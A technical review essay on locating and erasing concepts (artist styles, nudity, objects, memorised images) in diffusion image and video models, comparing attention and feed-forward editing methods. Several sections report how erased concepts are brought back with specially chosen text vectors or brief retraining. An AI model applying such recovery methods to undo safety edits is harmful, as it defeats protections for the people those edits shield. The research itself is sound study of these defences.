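Their own method uses the autoencoder only to prepare a change to the weights. It picks the U-Net block whose features are most closely linked to the concept and records what the block receives and adds for a small set of prompts. It then reduces the concept's features and converts the result back into an ordinary activation. Finally, it trains the block to produce this corrected output from the original input. The autoencoder is not needed after training.

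For nudity, the example pictures show strong features in a block near the end of the shrinking half. Earlier work had linked that block to the picture's overall composition, and a block in the enlarging half to colour and style. Xiahou and colleagues report that, across four concepts on SDXL-Turbo, their method's success rate in erasing the target was on average 36 percentage points higher than that of the best existing method.

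### Do features solve the problem or move it?

Features also overlap. OrthoEraser's dictionary has 3,072 directions in a 768-dimensional space, where at most 768 directions can be at right angles to one another. Any dictionary with more directions than its space has dimensions must contain some that overlap, so removing one feature can affect how later layers process some others.

The practical advantage of features over neurons probably comes more from when the edit applies than from how specific they are. ConceptPrune deletes weights for every prompt. OrthoEraser subtracts a feature in proportion to its activity, and the nudity features should be close to zero for a prompt such as a bowl of fruit. This alone would keep everyday pictures almost unchanged, even if the features were no more specific than neurons. The harder cases are prompts that partly activate the features for a good reason,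 such as a swimmer, a marble statue or a medical drawing, and scores on everyday captions are weak evidence of how well the method handles them.

Concept Acupuncturist gives up part of this advantage to make the change permanent. The corrected targets may be precise, but the block has to reproduce them with its ordinary weights, which are also used for other concepts. So whether the edit stays precise depends on the training examples, much as it does for ESD.

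Weights and features could be compared directly by erasing Van Gogh's style from the same feed-forward layers, once by deleting weights and once by suppressing features of the hidden units, until the style was equally rare in both sets of pictures. Whichever method left more pictures in the styles of Monet and Munch intact would be acting on the more specific kind of unit.

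## Does the answer carry over to transformer-based image models?

The evidence for pruning feed-forward layers comes from U-Nets, mostly Stable Diffusion 1.x. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use a stack of transformer blocks as the denoiser. When Li and colleagues tried ConceptPrune on Stable Diffusion 3, it removed the concepts but also most of the model's ability to follow a prompt. It isn't clear whether the feed-forward layers of transformers are less specific to concepts or whether the method was badly adapted.

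### Where the text enters

Some transformer-based models still take in text through separate cross-attention layers. PixArt-α has one in each of its 28 blocks, and all of them receive the same text vectors at every timestep. Their keys and values therefore depend only on the prompt, as in Stable Diffusion 1.x.

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use joint attention instead. Each block works on two lists of vectors, one for the image positions ($z_i$) and one for the tokens of the prompt ($c_j$). Each list has its own query, key and value matrices, but the layer then combines the lists, so that every vector can read from every other. An image position receives

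$$\text{output}_i=\sum_{i'}a_{ii'}\,W_V^{\text{img}}z_{i'}+\sum_j a_{ij}\,W_V^{\text{txt}}c_j ,$$

where the weights in the two sums together add up to one. The first sum does the work of self-attention and the second does the work of cross-attention. The tokens have a matching formula, so they read from the picture and from one another. Afterwards the image vectors pass through one feed-forward layer and the text vectors through another. In FLUX this describes the first 19 of 57 blocks. In the other 38, text and image vectors share the same weights.

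As a result, the text no longer enters through just one kind of layer. In Stable Diffusion 1.x, every cross-attention layer receives the same vector for "Van Gogh", but in Stable Diffusion 3, each block changes that vector. By the middle of the network, it may include details added by the text feed-forward layers or copied by attention from the half-finished picture. A value matrix in a late block could then receive a fairly complete description of the brushwork and only pass it on.

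Joint attention also complicates closed-form edits. In a U-Net, the text encoder supplies the input vectors that UCE needs. With joint attention, the inputs from the second block onward depend on the image and the timestep, so collecting them requires running the denoiser.

### Ranking blocks by what a word contributes

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, looked for the blocks that matter most for a concept in PixArt-α, FLUX and SANA, a smaller model that uses a language model as its text encoder. They measured how much the attention layer in each block adds to the image on behalf of a given word. For token $j$ and image position $i$, this attention contribution is

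$$\mathrm{cont}_{i,j}=\Big\|\sum_{h}a^{h}_{i,j}\,W_O^{h}v_j^{h}\Big\|_2 ,$$

where $h$ runs over the attention heads. The measure takes account of the value as well as the attention weight. In a layer with one head, a token with an attention weight of 0.9 contributes only 0.09 if its value has a length of 0.1 after the output matrix. A token with a weight of 0.2 and a value of length 5 contributes 1.

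The team averaged this score over image positions, prompts and random seeds, and selected the $K$ blocks with the highest scores. To check these blocks, they generated pictures from a prompt such as "the Batman walking through a desert" but gave the selected blocks a neutral prompt, "a character walking through a desert". This resembles LocoGen's prompt swapping, except that the blocks don't have to be adjacent. In PixArt-α, they replaced the input to cross-attention. In FLUX, they ran the model on both prompts and copied the text vectors from the neutral run into the selected blocks.

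The test covered 1,108 artists and 171 other concepts: celebrities, landmarks, animals, copyrighted characters, and sexual or violent content. The important blocks differed between models and between kinds of concept. SANA concentrated most concepts in a few blocks, while PixArt-α spread them more widely. In FLUX, replacing the prompt in relatively few blocks removed characters, places and celebrities, but animals were more persistent. Replacing it in two of FLUX's 57 blocks noticeably lowered the CLIP score for copyrighted characters.

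That last result may make FLUX look more localised than it is. A FLUX block passes its text vectors to the next block, so a replacement in block 10 also changes what later blocks receive, unless the experimenters restore the original vectors afterwards. The paper doesn't describe such a step. PixArt-α doesn't have this problem because each of its blocks receives the text directly from the encoder.

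In PixArt-α, replacing the prompt in four blocks was enough to remove the style of about 80% of the artists, but Picasso needed six to eight blocks and Van Gogh about 12. Zarei and colleagues suggest that abstract, simple styles occupy fewer blocks than detailed, textured ones. They grouped artists by the number of blocks needed and asked GPT-4o, a language model, whether the groups matched known features of the artists' work. This is thin evidence, because they don't report asking the same question about randomly formed groups, in which GPT-4o might also have found a pattern.

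They also compared their ranking with a search of every window of six adjacent blocks in PixArt-α. The best window lowered a measure of style similarity from 0.848 to 0.767, and the six blocks with the highest attention contributions lowered it to 0.778. The ranking gave about 86% of the reduction and was about 28 times faster. Still, the search found a better set even though it was limited to adjacent blocks, so the blocks where a word contributes most are not always the ones that control the style best.

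Like LocoGen, this method cannot show whether attention or feed-forward layers store concepts, because it ranks whole blocks by what their attention layers do. A block can get the same score whether its attention layer adds the brushwork itself or only adds a signal that the feed-forward layer turns into brushwork.

The team's editing experiments have the same limitation. To erase an artist's style, the team trained five of PixArt-α's 28 blocks to treat it as an ordinary painting, and repeated this for 30 artists. This worked about as well as training the whole model and did less damage to other styles and to image quality. It was also 15–20% faster and used about 30% less memory. When the team taught the model a new subject, such as a user's dog, training nine selected blocks gave better results than training all 28.

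The method is compared with training every block, so some of the benefit may come just from changing fewer weights. Training five randomly chosen blocks would show how much the ranking adds. Training only the attention layers or only the feed-forward layers of the selected blocks would also test which type of layer matters more.

### ConceptPrune and UCE on Stable Diffusion 3

Chavhan and colleagues also tested ConceptPrune on Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL, but both are U-Nets with separate cross-attention layers, so those results provide little evidence about transformer-based models.

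Li and colleagues provide a test on a transformer. They erased the same six concepts from Stable Diffusion 3 as from version 1.4, with the same prompts:

| Method | Mean erasure rate | CLIP score on everyday captions |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 31.42% | 25.37 |
| UCE | 35.08% | 25.36 |
| CASteer | 56.67% | 25.51 |
| SalUn | 92.75% | 25.82 |
| ESD | 95.83% | 21.36 |
| CeFlune | 96.83% | 24.83 |
| ConceptPrune | 97.75% | 15.16 |

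The unedited model already has an erasure rate of 31.42%, partly because the team chose prompts that work reliably on version 1.4. The detector found no nudity in 52.5% of the pictures that unedited Stable Diffusion 3 made from prompts for nudity.

ConceptPrune has the highest erasure rate, but probably because pruning damaged the model's general ability to follow prompts. Its CLIP score fell by about 10 points to around 15, compared with a drop of 0.2 on version 1.4. SAeUron had a similar score when it stopped version 1.4 from drawing ordinary objects. If the pruned model no longer draws what a prompt asks for, the absence of a parachute doesn't show that pruning removed anything specific to parachutes. CLIP scores were similarly low for all six masks, between 14.23 and 15.84, which also suggests a general failure.

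UCE, by contrast, left everyday pictures intact but raised the mean erasure rate by less than four percentage points, compared with more than 54 on version 1.4.

Li and colleagues adapted both methods while proposing a competing one, and they don't describe the adaptations in detail. For ConceptPrune, they had to choose whether to prune the image feed-forward layers, the text ones or both, as well as the percentage $k$ and the number of timesteps. Chavhan and colleagues had tuned $k$ and the number of timesteps for a U-Net that takes 50 steps. Users often run Stable Diffusion 3 with 28 steps, so a mask from the first ten would cover more than a third of the process instead of a fifth. If a few hidden units in this model are much more active than the rest in every picture, deleting the top 2% of weights in each row could remove most of what the layers do.

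Testing a range of $k$ values would help explain the failure. If a smaller mask removed parachutes and kept the CLIP score near 25, the reported collapse would reflect a poor choice of $k$ rather than a method unsuited to this model.

UCE's result is ambiguous for a different reason. If the adaptation used the text encoder's vectors as inputs for every block, they would be wrong for all but the first few, and the edit might change very little. We don't know whether Li and colleagues did this. Their survey of methods lists UCE as available for FLUX, either in its original paper or in its official code, so UCE's developers evidently consider closed-form edits possible in a model with joint attention.

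There is some reason to trust the comparison, because Li and colleagues also made a rival method work well. They adapted SalUn, which retrains the weights that seem most important for a concept. Its erasure rate came within about four percentage points of CeFlune's, with a higher CLIP score. SalUn's result also shows that changing the weights of Stable Diffusion 3 can suppress these concepts without ruining other pictures.

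Results for ESD, which they also adapted, suggest that some methods needed more tuning. ESD raised the erasure rate for nudity to 85% without changing the CLIP score, but the score fell to 14.54 when it erased Van Gogh.

Control through attention may depend on the concept, based on results for CASteer, a method designed to steer the outputs of cross-attention layers. Li and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 3 using its developers' code. Its erasure rate was 98.5% for nudity and 80% for Van Gogh, with almost no change in the CLIP score. For garbage trucks, the rate was 7%, slightly below the unedited model's 10%.

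### Finding the modules that respond to a concept

CeFlune, the method that Li and colleagues propose, searches attention and feed-forward layers together. Its unit is a linear module, meaning a whole weight matrix with its bias, such as the query matrix of one attention layer or the second matrix of one feed-forward layer. (The paper calls these "Unit Neurons".)

For an input or output $h$, CeFlune calculates

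$$\psi(h)=(\text{share of entries that are not almost zero})\times\frac{\sum_n|h_n|}{\|h\|_2},$$

leaving the near-zero entries out of the sum. The vector (3, 4) has a sum of 7 and a length of 5, so the result is 1.4. It is also 1.4 for (30, 40), but only 0.5 for (5, 0). The statistic therefore measures how evenly activity is spread over the entries, regardless of its strength. A module's response is $\psi$ of its output minus $\psi$ of its input.

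The method records this response at every timestep, once with a prompt such as "parachute" and once with an empty prompt, and averages each series over 60 random seeds. It then calculates a rank correlation between the two series to test whether the response rises and falls at the same timesteps in both. CeFlune selects the modules where the correlation is not statistically significant.

This tests for a response to a concept only indirectly. Suppose a module's response is 1, 2, 3, 4 at successive steps without a prompt and 11, 12, 13, 14 with the prompt "parachute". The word has a large effect, but the two series are perfectly correlated, so CeFlune doesn't select the module. A module whose response is irregular in both series can be selected even if it doesn't respond to parachutes in particular.

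An empty prompt is also a weak comparison, because even a module that responds to every object would show a difference. Li and colleagues ran the search for 40 concepts and found that some from different categories shared many modules. For some pairs, the number of shared modules divided by the number in at least one of the two sets reached 0.71. Two sets of six modules would have that overlap if they shared five.

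For parachutes in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the search selected six modules, about 2.3% of the linear modules in the whole model, with 11.17 million parameters in total. Li and colleagues don't say what kinds of module these are, but at least one must be a feed-forward matrix. The largest attention matrices in this model have about 1.64 million parameters each, and the linear layers that process the timestep are no larger, so six modules of those kinds would have at most 9.8 million parameters.

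The six modules are unlikely to include cross-attention key or value matrices. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the inputs and outputs of these matrices stay the same at every timestep, so a rank correlation over timesteps is undefined. A rule that selected modules with undefined correlations would have chosen all 32 of these matrices rather than six. CeFlune therefore seems unable to detect the matrices that UCE edits, so its results on this model can't show that those matrices are unimportant.

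The selected modules also affect images for other prompts. Averaged over the six concepts, setting their weights to zero gave an erasure rate of 87.5% but lowered the CLIP score on everyday captions from 25.75 to 21.47. Retraining the same modules gave an erasure rate of 96.83% and a CLIP score of 24.57. The search seems to find modules that can be trained to suppress a concept, rather than modules used only for that concept.

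CeFlune worked about as well on the two transformers as on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with a mean erasure rate of 96.8% on Stable Diffusion 3 and 93.2% on FLUX. It was less effective on the other two U-Nets, at 76.8% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 74.6% for SDXL. With joint attention, text keys and values change between timesteps, so the search can assess them in a way it can't in a U-Net. The paper doesn't include a list of the modules CeFlune selected in Stable Diffusion 3, which would be useful evidence. Its comparison with randomly chosen modules covers only Stable Diffusion 1.4.

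### At what depth should a video model lose a concept?

*Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) argues that each concept is easiest to remove at a particular depth. The paper tests this on two transformer-based text-to-video models, Wan2.2-5B and CogVideoX-2B, but the layers it searches are in the T5 text encoder, which processes the prompt before the video denoiser receives it.

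Their method, CLEAR, trains one sparse autoencoder on activations from all 24 blocks of the encoder while it learns which block to use. It compares prompts with and without the concept to estimate how much of a block's activity is specific to the concept ($S_{\text{spe}}$) and how much other prompts share ($S_{\text{uni}}$). It then favours blocks that make

$$\log\!\left(1+\frac{S_{\text{uni}}}{S_{\text{spe}}}\right)$$

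small. Once it has settled on a block, it subtracts the concept's features there each time the model generates a video.

Xie and colleagues compared CLEAR's choice with a manual search that tried every fourth block of Wan2.2-5B's encoder. The percentages are the share of video frames that still show the concept:

| Concept | Best block in the manual search | Frames with the concept | Block chosen by CLEAR | Frames with the concept |
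|---|---|---|---|---|
| English springer | 12 | 0.0% | 2 | 4.8% |
| Parachute | 8 | 15.8% | 6 | 18.4% |
| Nudity | 16 | 4.2% | 18 | 10.9% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that parachutes are best removed at a shallow depth and nudity at a deeper one. The springer results fit this conclusion less well, because removal worked at both block 2 and block 12, which are far apart.

A more detailed test on nudity suggests that the depth of the intervention mostly affects how much it damages the rest of the video. The unedited model showed nudity in 67.3% of frames. Intervening at any even-numbered block from 2 to 16 reduced this to 11.2% or less, but cut the score for how well the video matched its prompt from 23.1 to 11.0 or lower. At blocks 18, 20 and 22, the score was between 16.5 and 19.3, but 13.4% to 32.9% of frames still showed nudity.

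The figure for block 18 in this test is 32.9%, three times the 10.9% in the comparison with manual search. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the two tests may have subtracted the features with different strengths. In a separate experiment, raising the strength from 8 to 10 reduced nudity from 28.4% to 11.1% of frames.

Xie and colleagues also trained linear probes on each block of the encoder to detect nudity. The error rate was at most 4.5% in every block and about 0.5% in the last six. The concept is therefore easy to detect at any depth and is not confined to a single block.

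All of these interventions change the description that the denoiser receives without changing its weights. They can stop a request for nudity from reaching the denoiser, but they can't show which layers of the video model would generate the nudity. A similar search of the outputs of the denoiser's attention and feed-forward layers, taken separately, would test this more directly.

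## If changing a layer removes a concept, was the concept stored there?

Both lines of research tend to infer that if changing certain weights removes Van Gogh's style, those weights held it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested a similar inference in language models in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They found that knowing which layers causal tracing had linked to a fact hardly ever helped predict which layers to edit to change it.

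### Tracing a fact and editing it

One experiment used GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that it completes correctly, such as the country where a university is located. For each fact, causal tracing restored five neighbouring feed-forward layers at a time and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned.

They then edited the same facts with ROME, a method by Kevin Meng and colleagues that rewrites the second matrix of one feed-forward layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They tried this at nine different layers and scored each edit by

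$$\text{rewrite score}=\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 0.5.

If tracing finds the layers that store a fact, edits should work best where the tracing effect is large. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

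ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so most of the variation is probably between the last layer and the rest, which left little for tracing to predict. But they also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact by making the correct answer less likely, the closest counterpart to concept erasure. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

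They suggest that editing one layer can override what several others contribute, because information builds up gradually as layers add to a shared vector. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing finds where a model carries information while it processes a prompt, which need not be the best place to intervene, so they don't conclude that tracing is wrong.

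These numbers do not apply to image models. The experiment used short factual sentences in two language models and compared feed-forward layers only with one another, so its results concern depth, not attention. The reasoning applies better, because the transformer blocks of a diffusion model also add their outputs to a shared vector. Suppose the amount of Van Gogh's brushwork in a picture is $a\times b\times c$, where $a$ is the text encoder's response to his name, $b$ is the signal that cross-attention passes on, and $c$ is the feed-forward layers' response to that signal. Setting any one of the three to zero removes the brushwork, so three teams that each tested a different factor could all report that they had found where the model stores it.

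Deleting a layer can also fail to remove a style that the layer stores. If two layers each contribute enough brushwork for a viewer to recognise the style, it remains recognisable after either one is deleted, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that neither layer stores it.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best possible edit at a given location in a language model. They found that the best edits at random locations could work as well as retraining the whole model. They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour.

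The choice of location did affect erasure in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Li and colleagues erased less when they retrained randomly chosen matrices than when they retrained the ones their method selected. However, they used one fixed training procedure and did not search for the best edit at each location, so their result doesn't contradict Wang and Veitch's.

### Editing the same weights by different rules

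Comparing methods that change the same weights can separate the effect of location from the effect of the edit. The tests by Li and colleagues include two such methods, UCE and RECE. Both rewrite the key and value matrices of cross-attention, which have 19.17 million weights in total, and solve for the new weights in closed form. RECE also repeats the edit for other text vectors that still lead to the concept.

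| Erasure rate | UCE | RECE |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 79.0% | 82.0% |
| Van Gogh | 43.5% | 83.0% |
| Church | 43.5% | 90.0% |
| Garbage truck | 82.0% | 99.5% |
| Parachute | 70.5% | 97.5% |
| Tench | 93.5% | 100.0% |
| Mean | 68.67% | 92.00% |

RECE also has a lower CLIP score on everyday captions (24.34 against 25.65), mostly because its score fell to 17.59 when it erased tench. Without tench, the mean erasure rate is 63.7% for UCE and 90.4% for RECE, while the CLIP scores are almost equal at 25.91 and 25.69. RECE shows that UCE's limited effect on churches came from its way of editing rather than from a limit on what cross-attention controls.

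UCE and RECE are 23 percentage points apart, a much larger difference than the differences between some methods that edit separate parts of the model. ConceptPrune reaches a mean of 88.17% by deleting feed-forward weights in the U-Net. AdvUnlearn reaches 93.50% by retraining part of the text encoder. RECE falls between them, so these three methods are within about five percentage points of one another.

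AdvUnlearn is especially informative because it edits the text encoder, which never handles the picture. Li and colleagues list the edit as six linear maps with 7.09 million parameters, which matches the size of one of the encoder's 12 blocks. The U-Net's weights are unchanged, including those it uses to draw parachutes, yet parachutes disappear from 98.5% of pictures. In this case, the edit removes a concept from the pictures without removing the U-Net's ability to draw it.

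CeFlune provides another comparison of different changes to the same matrices. Retraining the matrices it selected erased more than setting them to zero. Replacing their outputs with those for an empty prompt gave a mean erasure rate of 83.33%. Li and colleagues also repeated the retraining without the term of its objective that penalises the edited model if the concept's name still shifts its prediction in the original direction. This lowered the rate from 96.83% to 71.58%. A researcher who had tried only this last version might have thought that the search had picked the wrong matrices.

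### What does it mean if the concept comes back?

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes between methods that steer the model away from a concept when a prompt includes it and methods that destroy the model's ability to produce it. Trying to bring the concept back may help tell them apart.

Li and colleagues used five tests to try to make erased concepts reappear, with 80 prompts for each of the six concepts. The table gives the mean over the five tests. AEGIS and STEREO are two more methods that retrain the U-Net. The second column is based on the weight counts they list for the parachute.

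| Method | Weights it changes | Erasure rate with ordinary prompts | Reappearance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Cross-attention keys and values | 68.67% | 61.43% |
| AEGIS | Whole U-Net | 74.83% | 59.13% |
| ESD | U-Net outside cross-attention | 86.00% | 52.67% |
| ConceptPrune | Second feed-forward matrices | 88.17% | 45.68% |
| SalUn | Half of the U-Net's weights | 86.67% | 41.48% |
| RECE | Cross-attention keys and values | 92.00% | 39.98% |
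| AdvUnlearn | Part of the text encoder | 93.50% | 30.05% |
| STEREO | U-Net outside cross-attention | 96.33% | 28.09% |
| CeFlune | A few selected matrices | 96.83% | 23.69% |

The reappearance rates do not group by layer type. UCE and RECE change the same matrices, yet ConceptPrune, which changes different layers, has a rate between theirs. ESD and STEREO also change the same part of the model but have very different rates. Ranking the methods by ordinary erasure rate gives almost the same order, with only ConceptPrune and SalUn swapped. Some of this match is expected, because a method that erases poorly leaves more of the concept for the tests to find. UCE, for example, left the concept in about 31% of pictures even with ordinary prompts.

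A high reappearance rate is fairly good evidence that an edit left much of the concept intact, though the test itself may supply some information about the concept. A low rate is much weaker evidence of deletion. Two of the five tests brought concepts back in only 7% and 11% of cases on average, while two others did so in about 70%. For each of the nine methods, at least one test brought concepts back in 45% or more of cases. ConceptPrune's rate ranged from 6% to 74% across the tests, so someone who ran only the least effective one would have thought that pruning had deleted nearly everything.

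AdvUnlearn had the third-lowest average reappearance rate, although it leaves the whole U-Net unchanged. A low rate therefore doesn't show that the denoiser has lost the concept. The edit may only have blocked the routes that these five tests used.

Li and colleagues also tried to restore Van Gogh's style by briefly retraining the edited models on pictures in that style. The erasure rate fell to between 1.5% and 18.5% for ESD, UCE, ConceptPrune and SPM. It fell from 99% to zero for CeFlune, which had the lowest reappearance rate in the other tests. Only AdvUnlearn kept a high rate, at 72.5%.

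Some of the style's quick recovery could be new learning, since Custom Diffusion can teach Stable Diffusion a new subject from as few as four pictures. The experiment can't rule this out because it has no control model that was never trained on Van Gogh's work. AdvUnlearn's resistance to retraining is also hard to interpret as deletion, since its U-Net was the original one. The retraining changed only the U-Net, and it may have worked poorly because the altered text encoder was still producing unusual vectors.

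### Activity that erasure leaves recoverable

Yang, Cao and Xu (2024), in *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models*, looked inside edited models to see what changes when a concept returns. They compared the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a version edited by ESD, giving both the same prompts. For channel $i$ of layer $l$ at timestep $t$, they computed

$$\rho=\mathbb{E}\big[\|z^*_{l,i,t}\|_1-\|\tilde z_{l,i,t}\|_1\big],$$

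where $z^*$ is the channel's activity in the original model and $\tilde z$ its activity in the edited one. In each layer, they called the five channels with the largest drop "concept neurons". These neurons are in the U-Net's convolutional blocks, not in attention or feed-forward layers.

They then gave the edited model prompts that make the concept return. For nudity, Van Gogh's style and churches, the activity of the concept neurons changed more than that of the other channels. In their example images, channels that ESD had silenced became active again. A later workshop paper of the same title, by Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), describes this as "incomplete and temporary blocking of concept generation path".

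This is more direct evidence than a reappearance rate, because it shows that the edited model can still produce some of the internal activity that went with the concept. But the team favoured this result by choosing channels whose activity had changed greatly after the edit, and such channels may vary more with any change of input. Comparing them with equally variable channels unrelated to the concept would help to rule this out. The channels also needn't store the concept, since a convolution may become active because an earlier layer has started to supply the concept again.

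Switching off the single most affected channel in each layer raised the FID on everyday captions from 14.32 to 17.31. Yang and colleagues think this is because those channels also serve other concepts. They therefore prefer to prune individual weights, which they choose by training. Each weight $\theta_i$ gets a number $m_i$ that controls how much of it remains, and training adjusts these numbers to minimise ESD's objective:

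$$\theta_i\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-10m_i}} .$$

At the end, any weight whose factor is at most 0.5 becomes zero and the others return to their original values. This deletes only about one weight in 100,000, yet it works better than ESD's retraining. With ordinary prompts for nudity, the erasure rate was 95%, compared with 80% for ESD. In two tests designed to bring nudity back, it was 86% and 82%, compared with about 40% for ESD.

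For Van Gogh's style, the team allowed the method to prune only cross-attention layers. This removed the style from all 50 test pictures, and most of the deleted weights were in the value matrices. For tench, the team allowed it to prune everything except cross-attention, and most of the deleted weights were in the self-attention and feed-forward layers of the transformer blocks. So where the deleted weights are depends partly on which layers the team allowed the method to prune.

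The result for Van Gogh also weakens one of the main arguments for feed-forward layers. When Chavhan and colleagues pruned value matrices with ConceptPrune's rule, much more of the style remained than after pruning feed-forward layers. Yang and colleagues used a different rule to choose weights and removed the style by deleting far fewer of them, mostly from value matrices. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Yang and colleagues also used a different detector, which counted the style as present if it was among a classifier's top three predictions. Still, pruning value matrices can work much better than the ConceptPrune results suggested.

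According to the workshop version, this kind of pruning eliminates the model's knowledge of the concept. But the method deletes so few weights that it seems more likely to cut connections the model needs in order to use that knowledge.

### The dispute over memorised images

Diffusion models sometimes memorise a training image and reproduce it almost exactly from its caption, whatever the starting noise. A memorised image is much narrower than a concept, and a developer who removes one wants the model to keep drawing similar things. But it is a useful test case because researchers can compare the model's output with the original to measure whether the image has come back after removal.

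Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, looked for the neurons responsible in the cross-attention value layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4. As in the experiment on styles by Basu and colleagues, a neuron here is one coordinate of the value vector. They measured how unusual each neuron's activity $a_i$ is for a memorised caption $y$:

$$z_i(y)=\frac{a_i(y)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are its mean and standard deviation for ordinary captions. Their method, NeMo, switches off the most unusual neurons, and lowers the threshold until the model's first denoising step no longer looks nearly the same for every starting noise. It then switches the neurons back on, first by layer and then one at a time, and keeps off only those needed to prevent the copying.

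For images that the model copies exactly, the median number of selected neurons was four. For 28 captions, only one neuron was selected. Switching off the selected neurons reduced the similarity between the output and the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, on a scale where 1 means identical. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers reduced it only to 0.80. This is strong evidence that the effect depends on which neurons are switched off.

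The neurons almost certainly don't contain the images. Each has 768 incoming weights, so four have 3,072 in total, while the compressed version of a single picture has 16,384 numbers. Some neurons are also involved in copying many images. Two in the first value layer account for 17% of the exactly copied images, one linked to pictures of people and the other to podcast covers. Hintersdorf and colleagues write in their abstract that single neurons are "responsible for memorizing" certain images, but they explain later that these neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the U-Net, such as convolutional and fully connected layers, carry it out.

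A year later, all five members of this team joined a new paper that challenged their method. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Dori*, compared NeMo with an earlier method by Chavhan and colleagues, which uses Wanda scores to prune the second feed-forward matrices. They then checked whether specially chosen text vectors could make the pruned models reproduce the images again:

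| Share of memorised images that the model reproduces | With the original caption | With specially chosen text vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 98% | – |
| Value neurons switched off (NeMo) | 20% | 99% |
| Feed-forward weights pruned | 0% | 72% |

The same procedure reproduced none of the images in a set that the model hadn't memorised, so the text vectors weren't supplying the images by themselves. The pruned models must have kept most of the information. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, 100% of the memorised images returned after NeMo and 53% after feed-forward pruning.

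Kowalczuk and colleagues also argue that memorisation is not local. They found 100 widely scattered text vectors that all reproduce a single memorised image. At the first denoising step, the activations from these vectors differed about as much as those from captions of different memorised images. The two pruning methods also selected different weights depending on which vector they started from. With feed-forward pruning, two selections for the same image typically shared less than 60% of the weights that appeared in either one. NeMo found neurons in four of the seven value layers it searched, while the feed-forward method found weights in all seven layers.

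These results show that there are many ways to produce the same image and that blocking one leaves others available. They are weaker evidence about where the image is stored. A hundred scattered text vectors should produce different activity in the layers that process them, even if a single group of weights later in the network stores the image. The first denoising step may also be too early to see the activity converge.

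Kowalczuk and colleagues' own solution uses many of these text vectors to retrain the entire model to produce similar but not identical images. Afterwards, only 2% of the memorised images could still be generated, and the FID on everyday captions improved from 14.44 to 13.61. They see this as support for changing the model globally. But the method changes more weights than pruning does and also trains against many text vectors. Applying the same training to feed-forward layers alone, or to cross-attention alone, would show whether the whole model needs to be retrained.

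### The case for feed-forward layers

A cross-attention layer computes the same value for "Van Gogh" at every image position and timestep, but his style needs different brushstrokes for a sky than for a face. Layers that respond to the unfinished image must therefore turn this fixed signal into particular strokes. The hidden units of feed-forward layers can do this because each can respond to a specific combination of inputs.

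The pruning experiments fit this account. Chavhan and colleagues and *Forget-It-All* each applied one rule to several kinds of matrix, and in both cases pruning the second feed-forward matrices erased concepts most effectively. Memorised images also returned less often after feed-forward pruning than after NeMo.

The best objection to the feed-forward view is that self-attention and convolutional layers also respond to the picture. Pruning self-attention erased little in *Forget-It-All*, but neither pruning comparison included convolutions. Hintersdorf and colleagues switched off neurons in convolutional layers, and this failed to stop the model from copying memorised images. That result somewhat supports the feed-forward view, but if an image is stored across many convolutions, the model could still reproduce it after losing a few neurons.

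The comparison of memorised images is also unequal. NeMo typically switches off a few thousand weights, while 1% of just one of the largest second feed-forward matrices is about 65,000 weights. Deleting more weights would probably make an image harder to recover wherever it was stored. When Kowalczuk and colleagues raised the share of pruned feed-forward weights from 1% to 10%, the memorised images no longer returned, but the model's general image quality got much worse.

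### The case for attention layers

All the text enters the U-Net through cross-attention, and small changes there have large effects. Swapping the prompt in two layers removes a style, and switching off four value neurons can stop the model from copying a training image. RECE, which edits cross-attention, also erases more on average than ConceptPrune, which prunes feed-forward neurons. Across the 16 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.x, the value vectors for each prompt token contain 12,480 numbers in total. These could specify a lot about Van Gogh's colours and strokes before any feed-forward layer acts on them.

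However, the layer computes those 12,480 numbers by multiplying only 768 numbers by fixed matrices. A value matrix's outputs for 768 independent text vectors determine its outputs for all other vectors, so it can't hold a separately chosen description for each of several thousand artists, objects and people. It can convert the information about them already in the text vector into a form that the U-Net can use.

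The information that distinguishes Van Gogh from other painters must therefore already be in the text vector or come from layers after the value matrices. Because CLIP learned to match captions with images, its vector for his name may well encode how his paintings look. In that case, the text encoder stores some of Stable Diffusion's information about his style, outside the U-Net's attention and feed-forward layers.
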